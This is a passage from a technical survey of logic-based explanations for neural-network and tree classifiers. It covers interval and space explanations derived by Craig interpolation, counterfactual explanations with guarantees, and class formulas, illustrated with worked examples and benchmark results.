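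The paper gives a lower figure for the full method, 241 freed pixels, although the method's final step should only increase that number. An average explanation therefore contains about 548 or 783 pixels, depending on which figure is right, and some of those pixels may be unnecessary.

Wu and colleagues had already used VeriX with DeepPoly to explain a network with many more neurons, a GTSRB classifier with 106,416 ReLUs. Each image took almost two and a half hours. These explanations are also sound but may be larger than necessary. With an exact verifier, VeriX took about 3.6 hours per image on a smaller convolutional network for the same signs. Bassan and colleagues write in 2026 that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

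## Can an explanation cover a region instead of fixed values?

An abductive explanation fixes features at exact values. If even one of those features is continuous, its guarantee covers a set of inputs with zero volume, in any number of dimensions. In the running network, x1 = 1.6 is enough to make the class of (1.6, 1.2) "high", but the inputs with x1 = 1.6 form a line segment, which has no area. The explanation does not cover inputs with x1 = 1.61, although their class is also "high" whatever x2 is. For (1.3, 1.4), the only AXp fixes both features, so it covers a single point.

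### From exact values to ranges

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, point out that a patient's exact height, 1.825 metres, is less informative in an explanation than a range from 1.75 to 1.84 metres. Their inflated explanation starts from an AXp A and gives each feature i in A a set of values Ei that includes its present value. The sets must satisfy

∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xi ∈ Ei for every i in A) → κ(x) = c.

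Each set must also be maximal, meaning that adding any other value would break the guarantee. If the sets are ranges, the inputs they allow form a box. In their survey, Kolárik and colleagues call any explanation made of ranges an interval explanation, whether or not the ranges are maximal.

The 2023 paper includes an example classifier that grades students. The quiz counts for 30%, the exam for 60% and homework for 10%. The final score is this weighted mark or the mark for an optional research project, whichever is higher. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project gets a B, and one AXp consists of the quiz and project marks. The program widens these two values into ranges in steps of 0.2 and finds that any quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and any project mark from 7 to 8.8 guarantee a B. The exact upper limits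 are just below 6.67 and 9. Smaller steps would get closer to these limits but require more checks.

For a categorical feature, the program tries adding each remaining value in turn. We cannot widen a yes-or-no feature in an AXp, because allowing its other value would free it completely, and an AXp contains no feature that we can free.

The result can depend on the order in which the program widens the features. Suppose it starts at (1.3, 1.4) and widens x1 first. With x2 fixed at 1.4, the class stays "high" for every x1 above 1.1. After that, x2 can't go below 1.4, so the result is x1 > 1.1 and x2 ≥ 1.4, which covers 29% of the "high" region. Widening x2 first gives x1 ≥ 1.3 and x2 > 1.2, which covers 30%. Kolárik and colleagues note that features early in the order usually get larger ranges, and that the explanation's volume is typically not the largest possible.

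Izza and colleagues tested their method on random forests of 100 decision trees, trained on 38 datasets. It widened the range of at least some features on 35 of them. Each explanation took about 7 seconds on average, but 144 seconds on the slowest dataset. Trees suit this method because they compare each feature with a finite list of thresholds, so the program only has to test the intervals between them. A neural network has no such list, so a program has to search for the limits of each range.

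### Finding the limits by optimisation

*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* replaces the steps with optimisation problems. Its first method, Onestep, uses a solver to find the nearest value of a feature at which the class can change, while the other features stay fixed or within the ranges already found. It then ends the feature's range just short of that value. Onestep solves two such problems per feature, one for each end of the range.

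Onestep's result still depends on the order of the features, because extending the first ranges can leave no room to extend the later ones. The second method, Twostep, therefore goes through the features twice. On the first pass it keeps only part of each range, such as half, and on the second it extends every range as far as possible. For (1.3, 1.4), starting with x1 and keeping half of each range, Twostep gives x1 > 1.15 and x2 ≥ 1.35. This covers 29.5% of the "high" region, compared with 28.8% for Onestep in the same order.

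An example from the Iris dataset, a standard collection of flower measurements, shows the difference. A linear classifier labels one flower "setosa", and the explanation for that label uses three measurements in centimetres.

| Feature | Value | Onestep | Twostep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal width | 3.4 | 2.51 to 4.40 | 2.84 to 4.40 |
| Petal length | 1.4 | 1.00 to 1.40 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Petal width | 0.3 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.38 |

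Onestep widens the sepal range so far that neither petal measurement can rise above its current value. Twostep uses a narrower sepal range, and its explanation covers 13 flowers in the dataset, compared with Onestep's 8.

The paper compares the methods on 12 datasets, using linear classifiers and networks with one small hidden layer. Its abstract gives an average gain in coverage of up to 72.6%, but this figure comes from a single dataset on types of glass, where the average explanation covered 2.52 instances instead of 1.46, including the one it explained. On the five datasets with 13 or more features, the networks' explanations covered only 1.00 to 1.07 instances on average with either method. Twostep was also slower, taking up to 4.95 seconds where Onestep took 1.94.

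Better ranges can increase coverage only to a limited extent, because a box has no slanted sides. No box that contains (1.3, 1.4) and stays inside the "high" region can cover more than 30% of that region.

### Regions of any shape

Labbaf and colleagues remove the restriction to boxes. A space explanation of class c is any logical formula φ over the features for which

∀x ∈ 𝔽: φ(x) → κ(x) = c.

They call the set of inputs that make φ true its impact space. By definition, this set lies inside the class region. A formula that is never true also meets this condition, so in their latest paper Kolárik and colleagues also require at least one input to satisfy φ.

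AXps, interval explanations and distance-restricted explanations are space explanations whose formulas have a restricted form. A general formula can also relate features to each other, as x1 + x2 > 2.5 does. A formula for the whole class region is also a space explanation.

The survey compares these forms on a small network with three features, each between 0 and 4, and the input (1, 1, 3). The AXp fixes x1 = 1 and x3 = 3, so it covers only a line. An interval explanation, x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3, covers 19% of the feature space. The space explanation x1 + x3 ≥ 4 covers 50% and is no longer than the other two.

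### Deriving a region from a proof

To find such formulas, Labbaf and colleagues use Craig interpolation, a technique from mathematical logic that goes back to a 1957 paper by William Craig. It starts from two formulas, A and B, that cannot both be true. An interpolant is a formula I that meets three conditions:

- A implies I.
- I and B cannot both be true.
- I uses only variables that occur in both A and B.

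For an explanation, A gives the feature values of the instance, and B combines the network's equations, the feature domains and the condition that the network predicts another class. A and B share only the feature variables, so the interpolant I contains no variables for the hidden neurons. Since I contradicts B, every input that satisfies I has the same class as the instance.

McMillan (2020), in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, traces the use of interpolants as explanations to the philosophers Hintikka and Halonen, and argues that the restriction on variables is essential because it removes concepts irrelevant to the conclusion. McMillan's method for neural networks uses frequencies in data instead of proofs. On MNIST, conditions on about three of 4,732 hidden units predicted with 98% precision that a network would answer "7". However, these conditions applied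 to only 12% of the images that the network classified as 7, and they do not guarantee the class.

We can derive an interpolant for the running network by hand. For (1.3, 1.4), the two formulas are

A: x1 = 1.3 and x2 = 1.4

In B, h1 = max(0, x1 − 1), h2 = max(0, x2 − 1) and h1 + h2 ≤ 0.5, with x1 and x2 between 0 and 2.

The output of a ReLU is never less than its input, so h1 ≥ x1 − 1 and h2 ≥ x2 − 1. Adding these gives h1 + h2 ≥ x1 + x2 − 2. B therefore implies x1 + x2 ≤ 2.5, but A implies x1 + x2 ≥ 2.7. This contradiction proves that the class is "high", and we can place the explanation's limit on x1 + x2 anywhere between 2.5 and 2.7.

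| Interpolant | Formula | Share of the "high" region |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | x1 + x2 ≥ 2.7 | 45% |
| Middle | x1 + x2 > 2.6 | 52% |
| Weak | x1 + x2 > 2.5 | 60% |

In logic, a weaker formula is true of more inputs, so the weak interpolant gives the widest explanation. Here it contains every box we could draw around (1.3, 1.4) inside the "high" region. The other 40% consists of inputs where one feature is above 1.5 and the other is small.

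The same approach works for any set of linear inequalities that has no solution. By Farkas' lemma, we can multiply some of them by non-negative numbers and add the results to get a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 0.2. The strong interpolant is the weighted sum of the inequalities from A, and the weak one is the negation of the weighted sum from B. The others lie between these two, at positions set by a number between 0 and 1.

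### Generalize, Reduce and Capture

SpEXplAIn, the program that Labbaf and colleagues built, offers three strategies, which users can combine.

Generalize computes an interpolant, starting from an instance or from any existing explanation. The new region always contains the old one, but its shape depends on the proof that the solver finds. Our proof did not split the neurons into active and inactive cases. Suppose a solver splits both. If h1 is inactive, B implies x1 ≤ 1. If h2 is inactive, it implies x2 ≤ 1. If both are active, it implies x1 + x2 ≤ 2.5. Ruling out all three cases gives the weak interpolant

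x1 > 1 and x2 > 1 and x1 + x2 > 2.5,

which covers only 47% of the "high" region. The formula describes the part of that region where both neurons are active, as they are at (1.3, 1.4).

Reduce shortens an explanation and widens the region it covers by removing conditions that are unnecessary for the guarantee. The remaining conditions are called an unsatisfiable core because they still contradict B. In this example, Reduce can drop x1 > 1 and x2 > 1, which leaves x1 + x2 > 2.5 and raises the coverage to 60%. A quick version removes some unnecessary conditions, while an exhaustive version continues until every remaining condition is necessary.

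Capture widens only the features the user selects and keeps the others at their current values. For (1.3, 1.4), capturing x1 alone gives x1 > 1.1 and x2 = 1.4. The strategy is more useful for studying how two features interact in a larger network. In a small example with three features, fixing x3 = 1 leaves the conditions x1 ≥ 3 and x1 − x2 ≥ 1.

### Results on three networks

Labbaf and colleagues tested SpEXplAIn on the heart-attack network, an obesity classifier and an MNIST classifier. The obesity network has 15 features, seven classes and 40 neurons in three hidden layers. The MNIST network has one hidden layer of 200 neurons. The table shows averages over 303 patients for the heart-attack network, with Generalize set to produce weak interpolants.

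| Method | Features no longer fixed | Conditions in the formula | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXp | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Intervals, starting from an AXp | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Generalize | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

Generalize was the fastest method and freed every feature from its exact value, but its formulas were more than five times as long as the interval explanations. The interval results also depend on the researchers' own program, which strictly limited the number of attempts to widen each range. They used their own because the existing program was for decision trees.

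Before reduction, the formulas had 51 conditions on the heart-attack network, about 46 on the obesity network and 209 on the MNIST network. These counts match the number of hidden neurons plus rival classes (50 + 1, 40 + 6 and 200 + 9). The running network's formula also fits this pattern, with three conditions for two neurons and one rival. This suggests that an unreduced explanation often describes little more than the instance's linear region, cut off at the decision boundary.

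Exhaustive reduction shortened the weak formulas for the heart-attack network from 51 conditions to 6.4 and the strong ones to 3.8. It took 8 seconds per patient for the weak formulas and 17 for the strong ones, so a short space explanation took far longer to compute than an interval explanation.

On the other two networks, exhaustive reduction did not finish within two hours for a set of 50 instances. The quick version took 35 seconds per instance to shorten the weak obesity formulas from 46 conditions to 42. On MNIST, the quick version finished only for the strongest type of interpolant, which was of little use because it fixed every feature at its original value. The weakest type produced MNIST formulas that were too long, with about 67,000 conditions.

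### Is a wider explanation always better?

If one explanation's region contains another's, the first is more general. But comparisons of interval explanations with those from Generalize consistently showed that neither region contained the other. This can also happen in the running network, where the strong region, x1 + x2 ≥ 2.7, contains (2, 0.8) but not (1.15, 1.4), while the box found by widening x1 first contains (1.15, 1.4) but not (2, 0.8). One way to avoid this is to apply Generalize to an interval explanation, which gives a region that contains the box. But on the heart-attack network this took 2.53 seconds and gave formulas of 63.5 conditions.

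Any two regions can be compared by volume. In *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) estimate volume by picking random points in the feature space and counting how many satisfy the formula. The table shows their averages for the heart-attack network.

| Interpolant | Share of the 13-feature space | Share in views of two features |
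|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.00077% | 0% |
| Middle | 0.034% | 34% |
| Weak | 0.35% | 49% |

The shares in the middle column are tiny partly because there are so many features. A box that keeps 65% of the range of each of 13 features covers only about 0.35% of the space. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, even a box that keeps 90% of every range covers about one part in 10^36, so random points would almost never fall inside it. Leopardi and colleagues measured volume only for the medical network.

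Volume also gives every input equal weight, whether or not it could occur. An explanation could cover a large part of the MNIST feature space without including any other image that looks like a digit. Counting real instances avoids this problem, but with many features there may be none nearby, as the optimisation results showed. The two measures can therefore rank explanations differently, and neither measures how easy an explanation is to understand.

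### Slices and projections

People can look at a picture of the region instead of reading 51 inequalities, but a picture shows only two or three features at a time. A slice fixes the other features at their current values. A projection shows every combination of the chosen features that lies in the region for at least some values of the others.

For the weak region x1 + x2 > 2.5, the slice at x2 = 1.4 contains every x1 above 1.1. The projection onto x1 contains every x1 above 0.5, because x2 can be as high as 2. Reading the projection as a guarantee would suggest that x1 = 0.6 is enough for "high", which is false when x2 is 1.4. The slice is correct, but only for x2 = 1.4. The projections of the weakest interpolants on the heart-attack network filled the whole plot, although the interpolants did not cover the whole feature space.

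Slices are also easier to compare with the true decision boundary, because a program can classify a grid of points in the same slice. In the heart-attack network, Capture's regions closely followed even some non-convex boundaries. After exhaustive reduction, Capture gave a larger region within the slice than Generalize in 65% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of features. In nearly all other cases, neither region contained the other.

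One slice linked high risk to greater age and lower blood pressure. Labbaf and colleagues think some of these relations resemble real-world ones, but doctors usually treat high blood pressure as the risk factor. A relation like this could be a reason to examine the network or its training data.

### Simpler descriptions of a region

Leopardi and colleagues also try to make the formulas easier to use by extracting simple shapes from them. One is the longest line segment inside the region, which shows how two features can change together without changing the class. For age (X1) and cholesterol (X5), both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one such segment is

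0.3 ≤ X1 ≤ 1 and X5 = −0.096·X1 + 0.24.

The segment is itself a correct explanation and is much shorter than the original formula. However, it has zero volume, like an AXp. It also reveals little if the region is about equally long in every direction, as in four of the illustrated examples.

In the running network, the longest side of the weak region runs from (0.5, 2) to (2, 0.5). The middle third of that side lies on the decision boundary, where ties are classified as "low", so a program has to choose a segment slightly inside the region.

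For MNIST, the paper instead finds the darkest image in the region, which shows how bright each pixel still has to be. The darkest images from weak interpolants were sparse and fuzzy, while those from strong interpolants looked more like the original digits. Leopardi and colleagues judge from the pictures that strong interpolants suit this purpose better, even though they cover less, but they did not test this with users.

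### Larger and deeper networks

SpEXplAIn handles additional features better than additional layers. Labbaf and colleagues resized MNIST images from 10 × 10 up to 50 × 50 pixels and compared SpEXplAIn's Generalize with VeriX, which makes one verifier call per pixel. VeriX's running time rose steeply with image size, while Generalize's stayed fairly stable because it needs only one call. When they increased the number of hidden layers from one to four, with 50 neurons in each, Generalize slowed down much more than VeriX. They suggest this is because their solver has no optimisations for neural networks.

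The group's September 2026 follow-up, by Kolárik and colleagues, addresses this problem by using each neuron's activation at the instance. The program can fix a neuron in its present state, so the solver no longer has to consider the other state. Alternatively, it can have the solver try one state first without ruling out the other. To choose between these options, the program moves from the instance towards another class and checks how the activations change.

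Fixing neurons saves time but can shrink the region the explanation covers. In the running example, fixing both neurons as active would limit the explanation of (1.3, 1.4) to inputs with x1 and x2 above 1, so it could cover at most 47% of the "high" region. The method relies on explanations of unrestricted shape because the condition that a neuron stays active can involve many features at once, which a box cannot generally express.

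Kolárik and colleagues report that the new method is substantially faster than the 2025 version and VeriX on MNIST and GTSRB, especially for deep networks, and that its explanations are more general. It also explained deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not handle. They note that VeriX+ has not yet been tested on deep networks. The new explanations are as complex as those from 2025, so users still need to reduce or visualize them to understand them.

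## What would have to change for the decision to be different?

The network in the running example classifies (1.3, 1.4) as "high". A counterfactual explanation describes an input that it would classify as "low" instead, usually one as close to the instance as possible. Here that input is (1.2, 1.3), the nearest point on the boundary, where the tie rule assigns "low". Its straight-line distance from the instance is about 0.141.

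### The nearest input depends on the distance

"Nearest" has no meaning until someone chooses a distance, and different choices give different answers for the same instance.

| Distance | Nearest "low" inputs to (1.3, 1.4) | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (Euclidean) | (1.2, 1.3) | 0.141 |
| Largest change to any feature | (1.2, 1.3) | 0.1 |
| Total change to all features | every boundary point from (1.1, 1.4) to (1.3, 1.2) | 0.2 |
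| Number of features changed | x1 ≤ 1.1 with x2 = 1.4, or x2 ≤ 1.2 with x1 = 1.3 | 1 |

The last distance, called the Hamming distance, ignores the size of a change, so lowering x1 to 0 counts the same as lowering it to 1.1. The other three distances depend on the units. If we measure x1 in units a third as large, each change to it counts three times as much, and (1.3, 1.2) is the only nearest input by total change.

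A search gives only an upper bound on the smallest distance, but a complete verifier can also prove a lower bound. For example, it can find a "low" input, (1.2, 1.3), within 0.15 of (1.3, 1.4) and prove that there is none within 0.14. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) applied verification tools to ReLU networks to guarantee both distance and coverage (every person receives an explanation). Most earlier methods that could handle neural networks guaranteed neither.

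In the other direction, the "low" input (1.2, 0.5) has no nearest "high" input, because the "high" region does not contain its boundary. Programs avoid this problem by requiring the new class to win by a small margin. Ignatiev and colleagues' 2026 work on counterfactuals uses a margin of 0.0001 for neural networks, which makes (1.5001, 0.5) the nearest "high" input. The margin slightly weakens their proofs, though, because a test for another class ahead by at least 0.0001 cannot rule out one ahead by less.

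### Closest worlds

Philosophers have a similar account of ordinary conditionals, such as "if Alice owned a property, the bank would lend to her". On the view that goes back to Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973), we consider the possible worlds where Alice owns a property and pick out those most like the actual world. The conditional is true if the bank lends to her in all of them.

Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, turn this into a logic for classifiers with yes-or-no features. Its worlds are inputs, and two inputs are more alike the more feature values they share. The basic operator, [X]φ, means that φ is true of every input that agrees with the current one on the features in X. If φ is "the class is c", [X]φ is the condition for X to be a weak abductive explanation.

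To check "if φ were true, ψ would be true", we find the smallest number of features that must change from their present values to make φ true. The conditional holds if ψ is true of every input that satisfies φ and changes only that many features.

Alice is a woman who has a job but owns no property. The bank's classifier accepts applicants who have a job and are either male or property owners, so it rejects her. The closest input in which she owns a property changes nothing else, and the classifier accepts it, so "if Alice owned a property, the bank would lend to her" is true. But "if Alice owned a property and had no job, the bank would lend to her" is false. Adding a condition to a true counterfactual can make it false, whereas an abductive explanation still guarantees the decision when more features are fixed.

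For (1,0,0) in the Boolean example, the closest inputs with another class are (1,1,0) and (1,0,1). The closest-world explanation is therefore "if x2 or x3 were 1, the class would be 1". This counterfactual is true of (1,0,0), but it is not a rule about all inputs, because (0,1,0) has x2 = 1 and class 0. That input does not make the counterfactual false, because it differs from (1,0,0) in two features and the closest inputs differ in only one.

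Liu and Lorini prove that changing every feature in a CXp would change the class. If changing a single feature would change the class, that feature is a CXp, but this may not be true of a larger set. For example, if x2 and x3 were both 1, the class of (1,0,0) would be 1, but {2,3} is not a CXp because either change alone is enough.

We can also use the same conditional to assign a provisional class to an input on which the classifier abstains. If the classifier assigns the same class to all the closest inputs on which it does not abstain, we use that class.

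With a fixed, finite set of features, a program can check in polynomial time whether a formula of this logic can be true. The time can still grow exponentially with the number of features, because the program may have to consider every input. If the number of features is unlimited, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm.

Continuous features cause more trouble. The input (1.3, 1.4) has infinitely many closest "low" inputs by Hamming distance, so no program could list them one by one. The input (1.2, 0.5) has no closest "high" input by Euclidean distance, so any statement about "all the closest" ones is vacuously true.

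### What changes and what must stay

Ignatiev and colleagues propose a shorter kind of explanation that needs no distance. Their conjunctive counterfactual explanation (CFXp) has three parts:

- the changed features, γ
- a witness, y, which is an input with a different class that differs from the instance s only in γ
- the support, δ, a set of other features that must keep their present values

The features outside γ and δ are free. The guarantee is

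∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xi = yi for every i in γ, and xi = si for every i in δ) → κ(x) ≠ c.

The set γ must also be subset-minimal. The definition can instead name the class that x must receive.

The instance (1,0,0) has two such explanations. The first changes x2 to 1. Its witness is (1,1,0), and its support is {1} because changing x2 to 1 guarantees class 1, whatever x3 is, as long as x1 stays at 1. The second changes x3 to 1. Its support is empty because x3 = 1 guarantees class 1 by itself.

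The possible sets of changed features are exactly the CXps. A CXp does not specify the new values, so the witness supplies them, and the support gives the conditions under which they change the class. To compute all three, the program first finds a CXp by deletion and keeps the input that proved the class could change, which is the witness. It then runs the deletion algorithm for an abductive explanation of the witness, but tries to free only the features outside the CXp. The features it cannot free form the support.

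The witness for the CXp {2} is (1,1,0). Freeing x1 would allow (0,1,0), which has class 0, so x1 stays fixed. Freeing x3 allows only (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), both in class 1, so x3 is free.

The program does not need to test the changed features, because all of them are necessary. If the explanation of the witness still held without one of them, we could return that feature to its old value and keep the new class. A smaller set of changes would then have been enough, but no smaller subset of a CXp can change the class.

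The choice of witness affects how much the explanation covers. For the "low" input (1.2, 0.5) and the CXp {2}, using (1.2, 1.4) as the witness means x1 must stay at 1.2, because x1 = 0 would give "low", so the explanation covers a single point. With (1.2, 2) as the witness, the class is "high" whatever x1 is. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore offer an optional step that looks for the witness with the largest winning margin. This step can choose a larger change than necessary. In this example it would choose x2 = 2, although any value above 1.5 would leave x1 free.

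For (1.3, 1.4), every CFXp covers only its witness. Even if x1 falls to 0, x2 could rise above 1.5 and give "high", so x2 must stay fixed. The same is true with x1 and x2 swapped.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, compare kinds of counterfactual by the properties they satisfy. Sceptical validity requires an explanation to guarantee a different decision. Feasibility requires it to use only values from the instance, as in "because you rent", while novelty requires it to use none of them, as in "if you owned", so no non-empty explanation can satisfy both. A CFXp with a non-empty support satisfies neither, because it combines new values with values from the instance.

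### How large the explanations are

Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. They used boosted tree ensembles and small ReLU networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, and allowed five minutes per explanation.

Closest worlds could be listed only for the trees, whose thresholds divide each continuous feature into finitely many intervals. The listing ran out of time for 428 predictions, about 11%. Where it finished, the median number of closest worlds was 19 and the maximum was 17,697. Computing one CFXp never ran out of time and took an average of 2.1 seconds for the trees and 0.3 seconds for the networks.

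| Average per explanation | Tree ensembles | ReLU networks | ReLU networks, improved witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed features | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Supporting features | 8.2 | 20.6 | 19.3 |
| Share of features left free | 58.3% | 17.4% | 22.2% |
| Explanations that cover only the witness | 0.2% | 21.8% | 11.8% |

A typical explanation for the networks lists about two changes and holds only if about 21 other features stay exactly as they are. More than a fifth of these explanations cover only one input, which a single run of the network could confirm. Thirty-five percent of the witnesses lay almost on the decision boundary, which made them poor starting points. The figures for trees look better partly because some tree models ignore many features. Among the features that the trees use, 48.9% are free.

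The next comparison is with three popular methods that return a single point without a guarantee. DiCE generates candidates and favours those that change few features. Growing Spheres samples points in wider and wider shells around the instance. The method of Wachter and colleagues balances the distance from the instance against the desired output. These are the results for the ReLU networks:

| Method | Predictions with a correct counterfactual | Features changed | Features changed by the CFXp | CFXp changes no more features |
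|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 3,755 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 79.9% |
| Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.8 | 1.9 | 97.2% |
| Wachter | 3,357 | 20.1 | 2.0 | 99.7% |

Ignatiev and colleagues warn against reading this as a general ranking. Wachter's method tries to keep the total change small, not the number of changed features, so counting changed features puts it at a disadvantage. DiCE does aim for few changes, and on four of the 21 datasets it changed fewer features than the CFXp in more than half the cases. This can happen because a CFXp is only subset-minimal, so a smaller set of different features may exist.

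A program can also add a guarantee to a point from another method by computing an abductive explanation for it. With DiCE's points, this left about as many features free as a CFXp did. In 9.2% of the network cases, the abductive explanation omitted at least one feature that DiCE had changed. That change was unnecessary, because the new class is guaranteed whatever value the feature takes.

### Leaving room for error

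A nearest counterfactual usually lies on or just past the boundary, so a person who follows it almost exactly may still get the old decision. In *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) look for a whole region of counterfactuals instead. For example, the explanation might give an applicant a salary range within which any salary would lead to approval, such as $50,000 to $54,200, rather than a single target of $50,000.

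Their method looks for the point x nearest to the instance for which

h(x + s) ≥ τ for every shift s with ‖s‖ ≤ ρ,

where h is the model's output, τ is the threshold for the wanted class and ρ is the room for error. If ‖s‖ is the largest change to any feature, the region is a box, and people can choose a value for each numerical feature independently within its range. Categorical features keep their present values.

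There are infinitely many shifts, so the program alternates between two problems. In the master problem, it finds the nearest point that works for a short list of shifts. In the adversarial problem, it looks for a shift that makes this point fail, and adds that shift to the list.

As an example, the instance is (1.3, 1.4), the wanted class is "low" and ρ = 0.05. The list starts with no shift, so the master problem gives (1.2, 1.3). Raising both features by 0.05 turns this into (1.25, 1.35), which is "high". With that shift on the list, the master problem gives (1.15, 1.25). No allowed shift now changes the class, so every input with x1 from 1.1 to 1.2 and x2 from 1.2 to 1.3 is "low". The centre of this box is 0.212 from the instance, compared with 0.141 for the nearest single "low" point.

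For a ReLU network, the program always stops after finitely many rounds if it is given a tolerance ε. The output is then guaranteed to be at least τ − ε throughout the region, so some points could fall just short of the wanted class. Requiring τ + ε instead of τ would close this gap. A decision tree's output jumps at the edges of its leaves, so the rounds could continue forever. Maragno and colleagues therefore replace the tree with a continuous function that gives the same classes except possibly on those edges.

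### Resistance to one chosen class

Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) introduces ViTaX, which lets a user name the class t that the network must not confuse with the current class y. ViTaX then produces a semifactual explanation, which states that even if certain features change by up to ε, the network will not prefer t to y.

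ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly small changes to them affect the score of t. It then uses binary search to find A, the longest initial part of this ranking that passes the verifier's test. The verifier bounds the scores over all allowed changes and checks that the lower bound for y is above the upper bound for t. For 784 pixels, the search takes about ten checks instead of one per pixel.

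Within 0.15 of (1.3, 1.4), as before, either feature can move alone, but both cannot move together. With t = "low", ViTaX would therefore return whichever feature it ranks first. The score of "low" is constant, so the two features tie in the ranking.

The guarantee has three limits:

- Only the features in A move, each by at most ε if the distance is the largest change to any feature. Every other feature keeps its exact value.
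- It covers one instance.
- It rules out t but no other class.

A third class could still win, although Wang and colleagues often describe the result as if the class stayed y. Suppose the allowed changes keep the score for "stop" between 0.6 and 0.9, "60 km/h" between 0.1 and 0.4, and "no passing" between 0.3 and 0.7. The test against "60 km/h" succeeds, but the network might output "no passing". The paper includes an optional condition that the highest score of t must exceed the highest score of every other rival. This would rule out any change of class, because y would then beat all its rivals, but the experiments did not use it.

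A smaller set A gives a weaker guarantee, because A lists the features that may move. The reverse holds for an abductive explanation, which lists the features to keep fixed. The paper nevertheless treats a smaller A as better because it focuses attention on fewer pixels. By that measure, a less precise solver can look better. On a small MNIST network, the exact solver allowed 130 pixels to move and an approximate one allowed only 111.

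ViTaX and VeriX prove different things, which complicates comparing their speeds. ViTaX took 12 seconds per MNIST image and VeriX took 700. On traffic signs, they took 47 and 1,536 seconds. In a separate test on traffic signs, Wang and colleagues kept the features in A fixed and replaced the others with values from images of class t. The network switched to t in about 30% of trials, so fixing A does not guarantee the original decision.

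CP-Star, the solver used for networks with up to 693,802 parameters, took about a minute per image. The paper cited for CP-Star has "Probabilistic Robustness Analysis" in its title, so these results may hold only with high probability, not for every allowed change.

### A different output is not always useful advice

Alice's rejection has two CXps, her gender and the fact that she owns no property, so changing either one would change the decision. Liu and Lorini note that gender is hard to change, so buying a property is the more practical option if she wants to satisfy the bank. They define a decision as biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, could change it. This is the case exactly when some CXp contains only protected features. Alice's gender is such a CXp, so she could also challenge the decision as biased.

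The support of a CFXp can make advice more practical by showing what must stay the same. For Alice, the changed feature is property ownership and the support is her job. She can move out of the city centre to afford a flat, as long as she keeps her job. A support of 21 features is harder to use, since few people can keep 21 things exactly the same while changing two others.

A counterfactual can also be correct about the model but harmful to the person. In the heart-attack network, one slice linked high risk to greater age and lower blood pressure. A counterfactual from that slice could involve raising a patient's blood pressure. This would change the network's output to "low risk", but the proof doesn't show that the patient's actual risk would fall.

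Other counterfactuals describe inputs that hardly ever occur. The *CONFEX* method (2025) uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. In one *CONFEX* example, requiring this set to contain only one class moved the counterfactual further past the boundary, so that it looked less like an adversarial example, but it ended up in an area with no data nearby. Basic conformal prediction guarantees the chosen probability only for inputs that resemble its calibration data, and a search for counterfactuals can produce inputs that don't.

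The bank may also retrain its model while Alice saves for a flat. Maragno and colleagues point out that allowing for error in a person's actions does not protect against changes in the model. Their printed example contains an arithmetic error, but a similar one works. Suppose a model approves everyone with x2 ≥ 1, and an applicant at (4, 0) is advised to reach (4, 1.2), which includes a margin of 0.2. If retraining tilts the boundary so that approval requires x2 ≥ 1 + 0.1·x1, the applicant needs x2 ≥ 1.4, and the bank rejects them even if they followed the advice exactly.

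## Can the whole classifier be explained?

Alice's explanation covers only her own application. A regulator might want to know how the bank's classifier behaves across all possible applicants, such as what share of them it accepts or whether gender ever changes a decision.

Explanations of many single decisions may not answer such questions, because even together they can miss part of a class. In the Boolean example, the only AXp of (1,1,0) is {1,2}, which covers two of the five inputs in class 1. In the running network, AXps cover only line segments and single points, and no finite number of these fills an area. Even the weak space explanation x1 + x2 > 2.5 for (1.3, 1.4) omits 40% of the "high" region.

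A program could use a verifier to find an input of the class that no explanation covers yet, explain that input, and repeat until the whole class is covered. The list of explanations could be very long, though. On the heart-attack network, weak space explanations covered 0.35% of the feature space on average. Covering the whole space would take about 290 regions of that size even if none overlapped.

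### A formula for each class

The alternative is to start from the class. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, represents a classifier as a set of class formulas, one per class, such that every input satisfies exactly one of them. The Boolean example has two:

- Class 1: (x1 and x2) or x3
- Class 0: not x3, and (not x1 or not x2)

The prime implicants of a class formula are the minimal combinations of feature values that force the class. For class 1 they are "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" and "x3 = 1". For class 0 they are "x1 = 0 and x3 = 0" and "x2 = 0 and x3 = 0". With yes-or-no features, an instance's AXps are the prime implicants it satisfies, so the only AXp for (1,0,0) is "x2 = 0 and x3 = 0". Joining all the prime implicants of a class with "or" gives the whole class region, so with such features the AXps together cover the class if none is missing.

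Class formulas can also describe numerical features if the classifier compares them with a finite list of thresholds. In one of Darwiche's examples, a decision tree uses age and body mass index (BMI), and its formula for the class "yes" is true for anyone who is under 18 with a BMI of at least 30, from 18 to 39 with a BMI of at least 27, or 40 and over with a BMI of at least 25. A ReLU network needs linear inequalities instead. The formula for "low" in the running network is x1 ≤ 1.5 and x2 ≤ 1.5 and x1 + x2 ≤ 2.5, but the formula for a network with millions of linear regions could be millions of lines long.

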